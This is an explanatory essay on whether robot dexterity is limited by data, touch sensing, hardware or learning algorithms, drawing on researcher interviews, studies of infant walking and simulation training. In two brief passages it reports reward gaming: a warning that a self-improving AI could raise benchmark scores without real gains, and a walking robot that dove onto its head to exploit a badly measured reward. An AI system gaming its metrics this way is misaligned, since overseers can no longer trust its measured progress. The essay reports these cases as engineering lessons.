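Goldberg suggests that conventional engineering may be most useful for getting robots into service, but he accepts that methods based mainly on data will eventually surpass it. The roboticist who writes the blog It Can Think, a former supporter of modular planning, agrees that they will. The blog's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* attributes much of the recent progress to cheaper data-collection equipment. A four-armed kit now costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. But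 the blogger expects human demonstrations to reach a limit, after which robots will have to improve through their own practice.

### Data that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) applies a similar argument to almost all work. Reed argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce superhuman ability in other fields, because such ability depends on deploying AI and collecting data in the real world. The essay rests on the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI companies lack the data their models would need for that practice, and in Reed's view better sample efficiency can't help when the data doesn't exist.

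Skilled workers have some of the missing knowledge, and some depends on experiments nobody has run. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI companies would need months of recordings before they could begin, and that their first attempt would then fail and they would have to learn how to use the new kind of data. Patel similarly expects AI to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field.

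Reed is right that even an efficient learner cannot learn from nothing, but if it needs only 20 hours of practice, somebody can supply that in a week. His argument is strongest where results arrive slowly, as in running a company for decades. When a robot folds a shirt, the result is clear within minutes. But household robots must also handle rare events, and a mishap that happens once in 10,000 hours will seldom occur during 20 hours of practice.

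Patel's prediction also assumes that a robot needs separate examples of each skill. He asked Levine whether every subtask would require thousands of recordings. Levine replied that, with enough variety, models learn to combine familiar behaviours in new ways. One of his laundry robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts and, when the second got in the way, threw it back in the bin. His team had not expected this. Another robot stood a fallen shopping bag upright, although Levine was sure that someone had picked up such a bag during data collection.

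Sceptics also argue that synthetic data is circular, because a model can't generate realistic examples of situations it doesn't understand, and it won't understand them until it has real examples. Mathematics and coding largely escape this problem because a computer can check each answer and discard the wrong ones. For a robot learning to wipe a greasy pan, the reliable check is to have it wipe a real one. But the circularity doesn't have to stop progress altogether, because a mediocre robot can try many pans, use the results to improve its model of grease, and then practise with that model. The objection is mainly a reason to expect progress to be only as fast as physical trials allow.

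### What automated research could speed up

On this view, automated researchers can improve how robots use data, but the data itself arrives only as fast as robots work. Suppose a skill needs $H$ hours of robot experience with today's methods. If $N$ robots each work $h$ hours a day, and better algorithms reduce the data needed by a factor of $g$, collecting it takes

$$T = \frac{H}{gNh}$$

days. With 10 million hours needed and 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day, this comes to about 20 months. An algorithm ten times as efficient would reduce it to two months without a single extra robot. So Levine could be right that real experience is irreplaceable, and better software could still remove most of the delay.

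Better algorithms could also bring the data sooner, because companies will put more robots to work once the robots are good enough to be worth having. Deciding what data to collect, which Levine is unsure about, is also partly a research problem. Automated researchers could help design the collection, though somebody would still have to run the experiments on robots.

Reed also warns that an AI left to improve itself in isolation could raise its benchmark scores without getting better at anything outside the laboratory. In robotics, a tenfold increase in $g$ measured in a simulator might disappear on real robots.

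### Levine's forecasts

Levine insists on real-world data, but he still thinks robots could be useful soon. In an interview the Dwarkesh Podcast published on 12 September 2025, he said it was realistic that robots would be doing useful work for real customers in less than ten years, and he hoped it would take only one or two. When Patel pressed him for a median estimate of when a robot could run a household autonomously, Levine settled on five years, or 2030.

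Levine thought this would require some luck and a combination of existing ideas, and he declined to estimate what share of physical labour robots would do by then. He still put real-world data first in May 2026, in an interview with Heater (2026) titled *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*. Jang, who expects to need much less robot data, predicts that the first two or three general-purpose home robots will go on sale in October 2027, but thinks they will initially appeal to only a few thousand enthusiasts. Tedrake, despite arguing for data in the debate, told MIT CSAIL that solving robotics "may take decades".

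## The view that touch and hardware are the limit

Levine and Davidson disagree about how much real experience a robot needs, but both expect recordings of that experience to contain what the policy has to learn. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks the recordings leave out the most important part, which is touch. He argues in a September 2025 essay that dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't capture and remote control captures badly, so more hours of the same data would have the same gap.

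He mainly criticizes two companies that make humanoid robots. Figure plans to teach its robots manual skills from first-person video of people. Tesla reportedly has workers fold T-shirts and pick things up while wearing helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras.

### Why more of the same data might not help

These companies hope to repeat the success of end-to-end learning, in which a network learns every step from input to output. Brooks replies that in the famous cases, engineers designed the early processing of the input. For speech recognition, they cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs. For image labelling, they used networks that detect the same patterns anywhere in a picture, a design inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. For language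 models, a program first cuts the text into tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000 for English.

People worked out long ago how to record speech, pictures and writing so that others could understand them later. Nobody has done this for touch, so nobody knows which measurements a neural network should receive.

As history this is only moderately persuasive. The Transformer handles images with less built-in structure than the networks Brooks describes, so engineers may need to know less about touch than he thinks. His point about missing data is stronger. Suppose each observation has a visible part $v$ and a touch part $\tau$, and the recordings contain the action $a$ but only the visible part. A policy that minimises squared error learns the average action for each view,

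$$\pi(v) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid v],$$

and its remaining error is $\operatorname{Var}(a \mid v)$, the variation in what demonstrators did when things looked the same. If people squeeze a dry glass with 2 newtons of force and an equally common, identical-looking wet one with 6, the policy learns to squeeze both with 4 and probably drops the wet one. A million more recordings would not change the 4. The error disappears only if the camera can see some sign of what the fingers would have felt.

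### What people lose when their fingers go numb

Each fingertip holds about 1,000 of the hand's 17,000 receptors for light contact. Some respond to gentle indentation, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks illustrates their importance with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long.

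But she did light the match. The videos show one person on one task, and she had no time to adapt. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about automating physical work, notes that people with numbed fingertips grip harder and fumble fast movements but can still hold a glass filled to the brim without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by eye. Other people farm, weld and do construction work with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and provide almost no sense of touch.

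The numbed woman could still feel the rest of her hand and the pull of her muscles, so a robot with no force sensing gets less feedback than she did. When a reader mentioned a law clerk born without a sense of touch, Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He gave the example of reaching into a bag's inside pocket, recognising the objects without seeing them and pulling out the right one.

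Brooks forecasts that the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called it a "few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*. Brooks bases his estimate on a rule of thumb about how long a laboratory demonstration takes to become a working product, and he thinks no laboratory has yet demonstrated real dexterity. The rule describes projects run by human engineers. Automated researchers might shorten the design work, but they would still have to wait for faults to appear in robots in the field.

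### Hands, motors and materials

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even with a perfect simulator and the best possible learning algorithm, today's robots could not do everything people do. One limit is hand strength, which better training data would not increase. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kg, and the Shadow dexterous hand, which its maker calls the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, can carry 4 kg. The article also mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, with 94.

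Some industrial robot arms can lift 2,300 kg, far more than a person can, but it is hard to fit strength and fine control into something the size of a hand. Electric motors scale down poorly, and small ones turn much of their power into heat. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, which is why most robot hands are still two parallel jaws, much like those of the 1960s.

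The British research agency ARIA is funding alternatives. Inference Magazine describes an artificial skin whose conductivity changes with pressure, a muscle that moves fluid within a soft pouch, and a set of magnets that replaces a gearbox. AI could suggest materials and decide where to put the sensors. But models of new materials need experimental data, and simulation is poor at predicting whether a skin will survive a month of heavy use. The magazine expects very good AI to reduce the number of physical prototypes without eliminating them.

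Existing machines already have faults of this kind. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) reports that several robots made by Agility Robotics began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. Unitree's popular G1 humanoid overheats and needs a 10-minute rest after every 5 to 15 minutes of work. It can therefore work only a third to three-fifths of the time, however good its policy is.

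### The remote-control argument

A reader of the Inference Magazine article replied that people can learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, not years. The reader wrote that if AI couldn't do at least as well after an intelligence explosion, the explosion wasn't a true one.

If a person can make a bed while receiving only the robot's sensor readings and acting only through its motors, then the robot's body and sensors are good enough for the task. There must be some rule for turning those readings into motor commands that make the bed, and the robot lacks a controller that follows it. Software could in principle supply that controller.

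The proof requires that everything the operator knows about the scene come from the robot's sensors. Many experiments don't meet this condition. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), a test of remote control with and without touch feedback, nine volunteers operated the real robot while standing where they could see it directly. Success under such conditions shows that the hand can do the task, but the robot's cameras might not capture enough information for it.

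An operator's failure proves much less about a robot's body than a success does, because the controls may be at fault. In *DEX-Mouse* (2026), operators succeeded more often and worked faster with the robot hand attached to them than when they controlled it remotely. In *PUPPET* (2026), which used a different robot, replacing a flat screen with a virtual-reality headset cut the time for a task from 95 seconds to 69. In *SPOT* (2026), ten people used a humanoid's two hands to retrieve an object. Novices using the best interface took 10.9 seconds on average, while experienced operators using the worst took 13.4. Performance under remote control is therefore a lower limit on what a robot's body can do.

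The argument also leaves open how hard the controller is to find. A person can learn to operate the robot in hours because they have handled things like wet glasses and tangled cables for decades and know roughly how such objects will behave. A policy has to acquire that knowledge. So the argument moves the problem from hardware to software and data, where Levine and Davidson still disagree.

Some researchers are now testing the idea directly by letting language models control robots. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Phillip Isola (2026) shares Jang's optimism about the newest models and notes that the robots might not have to change. He also says that these models still perform far worse than purpose-built systems. They also respond slowly, he says, because the model takes time to compute a response and the commands have to cross the internet. That delay matters little when a robot is putting away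 a book, but if the book starts to slip, the robot could react too late.

### What operators can do through robots

The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a four-year competition for remote-controlled robots, meets the conditions of the argument unusually well. Its aim was to let a person sense and act at a distance as though physically there, according to *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024). In the finals in November 2022, 17 teams competed for $8 million. The operators were judges who had never used the robots, had 45 minutes of training, and could see and hear the arena only through the robot (*Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation*, 2023). They then had 25 minutes for ten tasks.

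The tasks included flipping a power switch, judging the weight of objects, using a power drill and finding a rough stone by touch, according to *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023). *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) reports that moving around and talking to people were the easiest. The completion rate dropped most at the two tasks that required dexterity and touch feedback. This fits Brooks's view, but the robots had to do the tasks in order and the stone came last, so some may have run out of time or broken down before reaching it.

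Surgery is another useful test because surgeons have long operated through robots that relay little or no force. They can judge how hard they are pulling from how the tissue moves. But remote control can be slow. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), operators moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a robot. On the fourth attempt, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 seconds through the robot. The robot's tip took a shorter path, but operators broke the motion into 58 movements, compared with about 17 by hand. The gap in time was shrinking by roughly 27 seconds per attempt, so practised operators would probably do better.

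Information about force seems to help, at least for people who know how to use it. With the force-aware control system in *DexTeleop-0* (2026), experienced operators inserted a peg in eight attempts out of ten, up from six. Novices pressed more gently with the system but inserted the peg less often. The operator doesn't have to feel the force. In *SwapBot* (2026), 12 people used a robot to brush and cut while a screen displayed readings from its touch sensors. They succeeded more often and found the work less taxing than with a general remote-control tool.

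Household robots are slower still. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a post on the blog It Can Think, describes a five-minute attempt by 1X's humanoid NEO to load three items into a dishwasher under remote control. Slowness may also explain why few companies employ remote operators for ordinary work, even though plenty of people would accept low wages. An operator who takes three times as long as a local worker must earn less than a third of that worker's wage for the company to save money, even before it pays for the robot. Replacing the operator with AI would eliminate the wage, but the robot might still be slow.

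### Seeing force instead of feeling it

Brooks's argument has had one fairly direct test. In September 2025 his colleague Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 household tasks that he thought would require new techniques. Holson wrote that robots lacked touch, force feedback at the wrist and fine control of their fingers, and were precise only to about 1 to 3 cm. Brooks quoted this passage in full and agreed with all of it.

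Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported that the company's robots could do most of the tasks. The robots turned a key in a lock, washed a greasy pan and spread peanut butter, using cameras and two-jawed grippers with no force sensors. Holson had expected spreading and wiping to need force feedback. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts."

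The robots seem to infer force from pictures. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that a camera on the wrist sees the rubber fingers bend and the bread squash, and the policy judges the pressure from that. If a fingertip has stiffness $k$ and bends by a distance $\delta$, the force is roughly

$$F = k\delta.$$

If the fingertip has a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre and the camera can make out a movement of a tenth of a millimetre, the robot could detect a force of about 0.1 newtons. A softer fingertip would let it detect smaller forces but would hold a heavy tool less firmly. The method fails when something blocks the camera's view. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second also can't faithfully record vibrations faster than 15 a second, so it may miss the tremor of an object beginning to slip.

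The policies also fell far short of human performance. They succeeded 52 percent of the time on average, and Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. Most tasks needed under nine hours of new data, but only because the company started from a model it had already trained on a large amount of robot data. A model without that training succeeded at none of the tasks.

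How much this weakens Brooks's case depends on what he was claiming. He told one reader that he wasn't arguing about speed, only that current approaches couldn't learn the tasks at all. The experiment counts against that claim. In another reply, he described the bet on humanoids as matching all human dexterity at human speed, and no robot has come close to that. Physical Intelligence also trained on demonstrations through real robots, so its success doesn't show that video of people is enough for Figure and Tesla.

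### Recording and simulating touch

Some companies have begun adding touch sensing to their robots. Figure's latest humanoid, the Figure 03, has touch sensors in its hands, and 1X's NEO can estimate forces from the tension in the tendons that move it. The Chinese company Sharpa has shown a robot with touch sensors dealing blackjack under remote control. The It Can Think blogger cites these examples in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* as evidence that the industry already knows what Brooks is telling it. But Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are costly, more delicate than cameras, and still much worse.

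Robots need touch sensors, but their operators also need some way to feel what the sensors measure. Otherwise the recorded actions won't depend on those measurements, except where the operator could see the same thing, and a policy that copies the actions gains nothing from using touch. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT told Quanta Magazine (2026) that to build robots that work like humans, "we have to master physics". His group has built a robot hand that records touch across its fingers and palm. It moves in parallel with the operator's own hand, about 10 cm away, and the operator feels the forces at its joints.

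Reinforcement learning does not need an operator to demonstrate the task. A robot that practises alone can discover that a certain vibration means the glass is slipping, even if no demonstrator ever felt it. The touch problem then looks more like Levine's problem of collecting experience, and a better algorithm could reduce the number of glasses the robot breaks while learning.

Practising in simulation would be cheaper, but touch is especially hard to simulate. The program has to calculate how a soft fingertip deforms and when it slips, the physics Goldberg describes as poorly understood. It then has to predict the output of a particular sensor, and sensors differ from one hand to the next and change as they wear. It is easier to simulate whether a finger is touching something at all, and this crude signal may be enough for some in-hand manipulation. Automated researchers could write better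 contact simulators and fit them to measurements from real sensors, but to get those measurements, someone would still have to press the sensors against many real objects.

### Which tasks each side's evidence covers

The remote-control argument is most convincing for tasks that a robot can see clearly and do slowly, such as folding laundry, moving goods or wiping a pan. Operators and learned policies have both done such tasks with simple grippers. The argument is also fairly strong for factory work, where engineers can rearrange the task to suit the machine. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* points out that a robot doesn't need fingers to hold a welding torch if the torch is part of its arm.

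In the same essay, the author concedes that the tasks closest to Brooks's examples are still hard for robots. Fastening a connector behind a flange or a screw inside a cabinet means working by feel, and most grippers have almost no sense of touch. Routing floppy cables is still overwhelmingly manual work. The author guesses that a few percent of the tasks in an automated industrial economy would defeat today's machines, but that economy consists mainly of factories, mines and construction sites, and leaves out most services. The share of tasks that depend on touch could be much larger in nursing and elderly care, where a robot would have to support a person's weight without bruising them.

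Neither side has good evidence on the tasks that fall between these. In January 2026 Holson published a harder set of tasks, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them. The obstacle could be the hands, the sensors or the policies. Skilled operators could help settle this by controlling the same robots on the same tasks, guided only by the robots' sensors.

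Physical Intelligence attributed its failures on the two hardest tasks it missed to its gripper, which was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. No amount of training data would have fixed either problem. The sleeve task requires only a narrower gripper, which the company plans for its next version.

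## How much practice humans and animals need

Davidson expects automated researchers to find an algorithm that can learn a job from as little experience as a person needs. People show that such learning is possible, but their experience is easy to undercount. A teenager who learns to drive in a few weeks has been seeing, moving and judging distances since infancy, with a brain that evolution had already shaped for those tasks.

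### Learning to walk

Infants practise walking a great deal. Adolph, Cole and colleagues counted steps and falls during ordinary play in *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012). Earlier researchers had mostly watched children walk straight across a mat. The team filmed 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months for an hour each, in a playroom with a parent or carer, according to Jarrett's *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (2012). Those aged 12 months or more averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, although the infants were moving only about a third of the time.

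Jarrett extrapolates this to 14,000 steps and 100 falls in six hours, about half of a toddler's waking day. Toddlers may move more in an hour in a playroom than in a typical hour at home, and *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives a lower figure of about 9,000 steps a day. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda (2014), in *The Costs and Benefits of Development*, say that skilled walking takes months to develop. If it takes three to six months, a child takes 0.8 to 2.5 million steps and falls perhaps 9,000 to 18,000 times before walking well. At about two hours of movement a day, that is 180 to 360 hours of practice, which a robot running continuously could do in one or two weeks.

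The estimate starts at the first steps, so it leaves out months of kicking, crawling and shuffling along furniture. Researchers don't know how much of this earlier practice walking requires, and some of what infants learn from it doesn't carry over to walking. At 12 months, experienced crawlers can tell a safe slope from a risky one to within 2 degrees. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda report that new walkers of the same age step over the edge of a 50-degree slope in 75 percent of trials. A child needs new experience to judge slopes in a new posture, even in the same body. But new walkers don't start from nothing, because they fall no more often than experienced crawlers after adjusting for the greater distance they travel.

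Infants also practise in short bursts along irregular paths. *Variety Wins*, a study of learning to walk that used soccer-playing robots, argues that such variety is essential because no two steps happen under exactly the same conditions. An hour of a toddler's play may therefore teach more than an hour of a robot repeating one motion, so comparing the two in hours could mislead.

### Animals that walk within hours

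A foal walks within hours of birth, so it doesn't need hundreds of hours of practice. *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans* (Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni, 2009) compared 24 species of mammals that walk on the ground. Hoofed animals start walking within hours of birth, rodents and small carnivores within days or weeks, and other primates within months, while humans take about a year. When researchers count from conception instead of birth, adult brain mass accounts for 94 percent of the variation between species in the time to walking, and leg anatomy for another 3.8 percent. Humans start walking at about the age the model predicts for a mammal with such a large brain.

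This suggests that brain development has more influence than practice on when an animal first walks. Sheep and elk have longer pregnancies, according to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, so their young do more of their developing before birth rather than developing unusually fast. Practice has some effect. *The development of walking* (1983) notes that regular stepping can bring a baby's first independent steps forward, though in most societies they rarely come before about nine months. The correlation with brain mass is also not conclusive, because many things last longer in animals with large brains, including the time they spend moving in the womb.

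Rat pups don't walk on their own until about 14 days old, and kittens don't walk normally until about 44 days. However, *Gait Transitions in Human Infants* reports that both can make coordinated steps well before then if someone supports them on a moving treadmill. Young kittens can still walk, trot and gallop after researchers cut the spinal cord, which disconnects the hind legs from the brain. The basic rhythm of walking therefore seems to come from circuits in the spinal cord that need little or no practice.

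Human babies also make stepping movements at birth. If their thousands of falls mainly teach them balance and judgement, then their 180 to 360 hours of practice refine a skill they partly had already. A robot whose policy starts with random numbers has to learn stepping as well.

### Adapting to an unfamiliar force

Adults can adjust a skill they already have much faster than infants acquire one. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, asked eight adults to grip the handle of a robot arm and move it 10 cm at a time towards targets on a screen. Motors in the arm then pushed the hand off course with a force

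$$\mathbf{f} = B\mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity of the hand and $B$ is a fixed two-by-two matrix. With the matrix they used for one group, a hand moving right at 0.4 metres a second met a force of about 6 newtons, roughly the weight of a 600-gram bag, partly against its motion and partly to the side.

At first the force badly distorted the hand's path. After each person had made about 1,000 reaches, the paths were almost as straight as without the force. *The influence of catch trials on the consolidation of motor memory* reports a later experiment in which people adapted this well within sessions of 208 to 256 reaches. If each reach lasts half a second, a session contains about two minutes of movement.

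When the experimenters removed the force without warning, people's hands swerved the other way, in roughly a mirror image of the original error. They had apparently learned to predict the force and push against it. They also swerved in an area where they had never felt the force, so they had not just memorised a correction for each position. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, dispute part of this interpretation. In their experiment the mirror image was weak or absent, and they think people learn to aim at a shifted target instead of changing how they move towards it.

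Either way, the participants had little to learn. The matrix $B$ contains only four numbers, and someone who already controls their arm well only has to correct for its effect. Children start reaching for objects at about three months, so the participants, who were 24 to 39 years old, had decades of practice. The closest equivalent for a robot is a working policy that has to adjust to a heavier tool. The experiment doesn't show how much data a robot would need to learn to reach in the first place.

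### The teenage driver

People who expect better algorithms to solve the data shortage often point out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Transformer gives this figure in its account of Davidson's view and adds that Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more data to train its cars.

The 20 hours leave out everything the teenager learned before starting to drive. A 17-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 99,000 hours of experience, or 5,000 times as much. During that time they have judged the speed of cars while crossing roads, probably ridden a bicycle, and watched other people drive. They can read signs, guess that a child might run after a ball, and understand an instructor who tells them to brake earlier. In driving lessons, they mostly learn to apply this knowledge using a steering wheel and two or three pedals. Engineers also designed those controls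 and the road signs for people to learn quickly.

The comparison also involves different standards of success. After 20 hours, a learner can usually manage ordinary traffic with an adult in the next seat, whereas Waymo's cars have to handle rare emergencies with nobody at the wheel. Some of the extra data is needed for reliability that the learner hasn't yet shown.

Still, people look very efficient even when their whole childhood is counted. Goldberg's estimate of 876 million hours is nearly 9,000 times the hours a 17-year-old has spent awake. By Jang's figures, robotics companies already train on millions of hours of egocentric video. Two million hours would be 20 childhoods' worth, yet no robot has the physical skills of a teenager. A shortage of video hours can't explain that, so some of the difference must come from something else, such as the learning algorithm, the sense of touch,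 the brain's starting condition, or the fact that a child acts on the world as well as watching it.

Every person has to go through childhood separately, but a company that had trained one robot on 99,000 hours of experience could copy the result to a million others. It would then be realistic to compare robots with people on the basis of 20 hours for each new skill. A hundred robots working continuously could collect 99,000 hours of experience in about six weeks, although nobody knows how to turn that experience into the general competence of a teenager.

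### The objection from evolution

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) says that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that this wiring also lets animals learn quickly. For example, he notes that deer mouse pups raised by foster mothers of another species still grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He argues that researchers who search for a clever learning algorithm misunderstand how animals become competent so quickly.

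He describes evolution as an outer loop that selects genomes over many generations, and learning as an inner loop that adjusts a single brain during its lifetime. A robot policy that starts with random numbers has to get from its training data what an animal gets from both loops. Comparing its training with a child's practice therefore leaves out what the child inherited from evolution.

The obvious reply is that evolution can't have passed on very much, because the genome is small. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four chemicals, so it takes 2 bits to record. The total is

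$$3\times10^9 \times 2 = 6\times10^9 \text{ bits},$$

or 750 megabytes, which Zador rounds up to about 1 gigabyte. The brain has roughly $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Specifying where one connection goes takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a complete wiring diagram would need about $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, instead of a list of its connections. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea further. Zador suspects that the limit is useful, because compact rules are more likely to work for many tasks. He notes that the visual and auditory cortex are wired quite similarly. This part of his argument is encouraging for Davidson, because whatever evolution supplied would take up less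 space than a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which needs about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

However, a short answer can take a long time to find. A 40-bit password fits into five bytes, but someone who learns only whether each guess is right will need about 550 billion guesses on average. If the password check also showed which bits were correct, a few dozen guesses would be more than enough. The genome's size limits how much detail evolution could store, but the number of trials evolution needed to find that detail depended on how much information each trial provided.

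Evolution got little information from each trial. An animal might fall, recover and catch its prey thousands of times, but these events affect the next generation's genes only through how many offspring the animal leaves. Zador writes that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and the experience of quadrillions of individuals. One hour from each of a quadrillion animals would total more than a million times Goldberg's 876 million hours.

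This number is a poor guide to what a deliberate search would require. Evolution was also selecting for digestion and resistance to disease, and it could not measure a young animal's progress and adjust its genes accordingly. Zador himself thinks artificial evolution may be much faster than natural evolution. He also argues that matching human abilities will require a machine built on the same principles as a brain. That looks less convincing now that language models can write and reason without the physical skills of a mouse, but their progress fits his observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, are harder to build.

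### Repeating the search or avoiding it

Automated researchers could try to repeat evolution's search in simulation. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) cites a project that collected 80 hours of simulated walking in 20 minutes, 240 times faster than real time. At that speed, 1,000 simulators could test a million candidate starting points for a robot's brain in five weeks, giving each one 200 hours of practice, about as much as an infant gets. The same simulators would need 95 million years to test a quadrillion candidates.

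So a search on evolution's scale is impractical, but testing a million well-chosen candidates would be practical if researchers learned enough from each one about what to try next. Automated researchers might be good at choosing them. The calculation is for walking, though, which can be simulated comparatively well. The simulator would be less accurate for handling cloth or wet dishes, and a long search might produce a starting point fitted to the simulator's errors.

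Copying some of evolution's results would be a shortcut. Image-recognition networks already use ideas from the visual cortex, and Zador hoped that detailed brain maps would suggest more designs, citing a project to map every connection in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Such a map shows how neurons connect in one animal, but researchers would still have to work out which features matter for learning.

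Pretraining, which means first training a network on other data, is a more practical substitute. It gives the network some of the knowledge that an animal inherits or learns early in life. Physical Intelligence's household robots needed little new data because they started from a pretrained model, which supports Zador's emphasis on the starting point. But the company had trained that model on real robot data, so this shortcut still depends on the data that is scarce.

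### A robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes

Engineers can also supply the starting point by hand. Smith and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a four-legged Unitree A1 robot to walk in the real world, without demonstrations or simulated training data for the walking policy. The robot took 20 actions a second and needed about 20,000 samples, or 17 minutes of data. Training took about 20 minutes in total on a laptop with one graphics processor.

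The robot began by shuffling and edging backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily, and after ten it was taking large steps but losing its balance. After 15 minutes it was walking more cautiously and staying upright. The team repeated the training four times on a foam-covered floor, then trained the robot on a mattress, deep bark, a lawn and a hiking trail. It learned to walk on each surface in about the same time. Earlier attempts to train legged robots in the real world had mostly taken one to two hours, often with simpler robots.

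The speed came more from careful engineering than from a new algorithm. For every action the robot took, the team made about 20 updates to the part of the network that predicts future reward, and they used standard techniques to keep the network from overfitting. This let the robot learn more from each sample. The team also limited each joint to a small range around a chosen standing pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without that limit.

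Much of the engineers' knowledge went into those choices. They tuned the algorithm in simulation, wrote a reward for moving forward at the right speed, and borrowed a policy that got the robot back on its feet after a fall. The project that produced that policy had already used about a million simulated samples. In early trials, the real robot learned to dive onto its head, which earned a high reward because the engineers had measured forward speed relative to the robot's own body. They changed the measurement and adjusted the standing pose so that the robot would fall less often.

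Twenty minutes is far less than an infant's 180 to 360 hours, but the robot learned a much narrower skill. It had four legs, walked forward without vision, and trained separately for each surface. A toddler balances on two legs, changes direction, carries toys and decides where to go. The result shows that a learner can succeed with very little real data when someone has already narrowed the problem.

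Automated researchers could plausibly do much of that narrowing by writing rewards, choosing joint limits and tuning algorithms in simulation, tasks well suited to AI systems that are strong at coding. But the engineers knew in advance what a sensible standing pose for a robot dog looked like. It is much less clear which movements to rule out for tying a bag or changing a bandage, and every new task would need its own set of choices unless the researchers found general ones.

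### Human learning in a robot's body

Even a perfect copy of human learning might not work as well in a robot. The human brain evolved together with the human body, and it receives signals from thousands of touch receptors that most robots lack. A starting point for learning that suits five flexible fingers might not suit a two-jawed clamp. Even a small change in how the body moves can matter a lot, as it did for the infants who misjudged slopes after they stood up.

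However, people can also learn to control machines that look nothing like them. Drivers learn to sense the edges of a car, and crane operators learn to allow for a swinging load. In the ANA Avatar XPRIZE finals, judges operated unfamiliar robots after 45 minutes of training. But these operators could see what the machine was doing and already understood the objects it was handling, so they only had to learn the controls.

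People who use split-hook prostheses have to adapt more thoroughly, because the hook replaces the hand itself. Researchers could test a robot learning algorithm in a similar way by fitting a robot with an unfamiliar hand and measuring how many hours it takes to relearn its old tasks. If an algorithm developed mainly on digital tasks enabled the robot to relearn them in 20 hours, that would be better evidence for Davidson's forecast than any comparison with teenage drivers.

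## Simulation training for walking robots and racing drones

Smith and colleagues trained their robot in the real world. The more common method for legged robots is to train a policy in a simulator, where the robot can fall any number of times, and then copy the finished policy onto a physical machine. This sim-to-real transfer works so well for walking that real robots supply almost none of the training data.

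### How the training works

The simulator treats the robot as a set of rigid parts connected by joints. It uses the forces the motors exert to calculate how each part accelerates, which feet touch the ground and how hard the ground pushes back. It then moves time forward by a few milliseconds and repeats the calculation.

A graphics processor can do this for thousands of robots at once. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. All the copies used the same policy. Each took 24 actions, covering about half a second, and the learning algorithm then used all 98,304 samples to adjust the policy. The copies began on easy ground. A copy that walked off the edge of its eight-metre square moved to a harder square, with higher steps or steeper slopes.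 A copy that covered less than half the distance required by its commanded speed went back to an easier square.

The reward had nine terms. One of the main ones compares the robot's horizontal velocity $\mathbf{v}$ with the velocity $\mathbf{v}^*$ that it was told to reach:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{v}^*-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}{0.25}\right).$$

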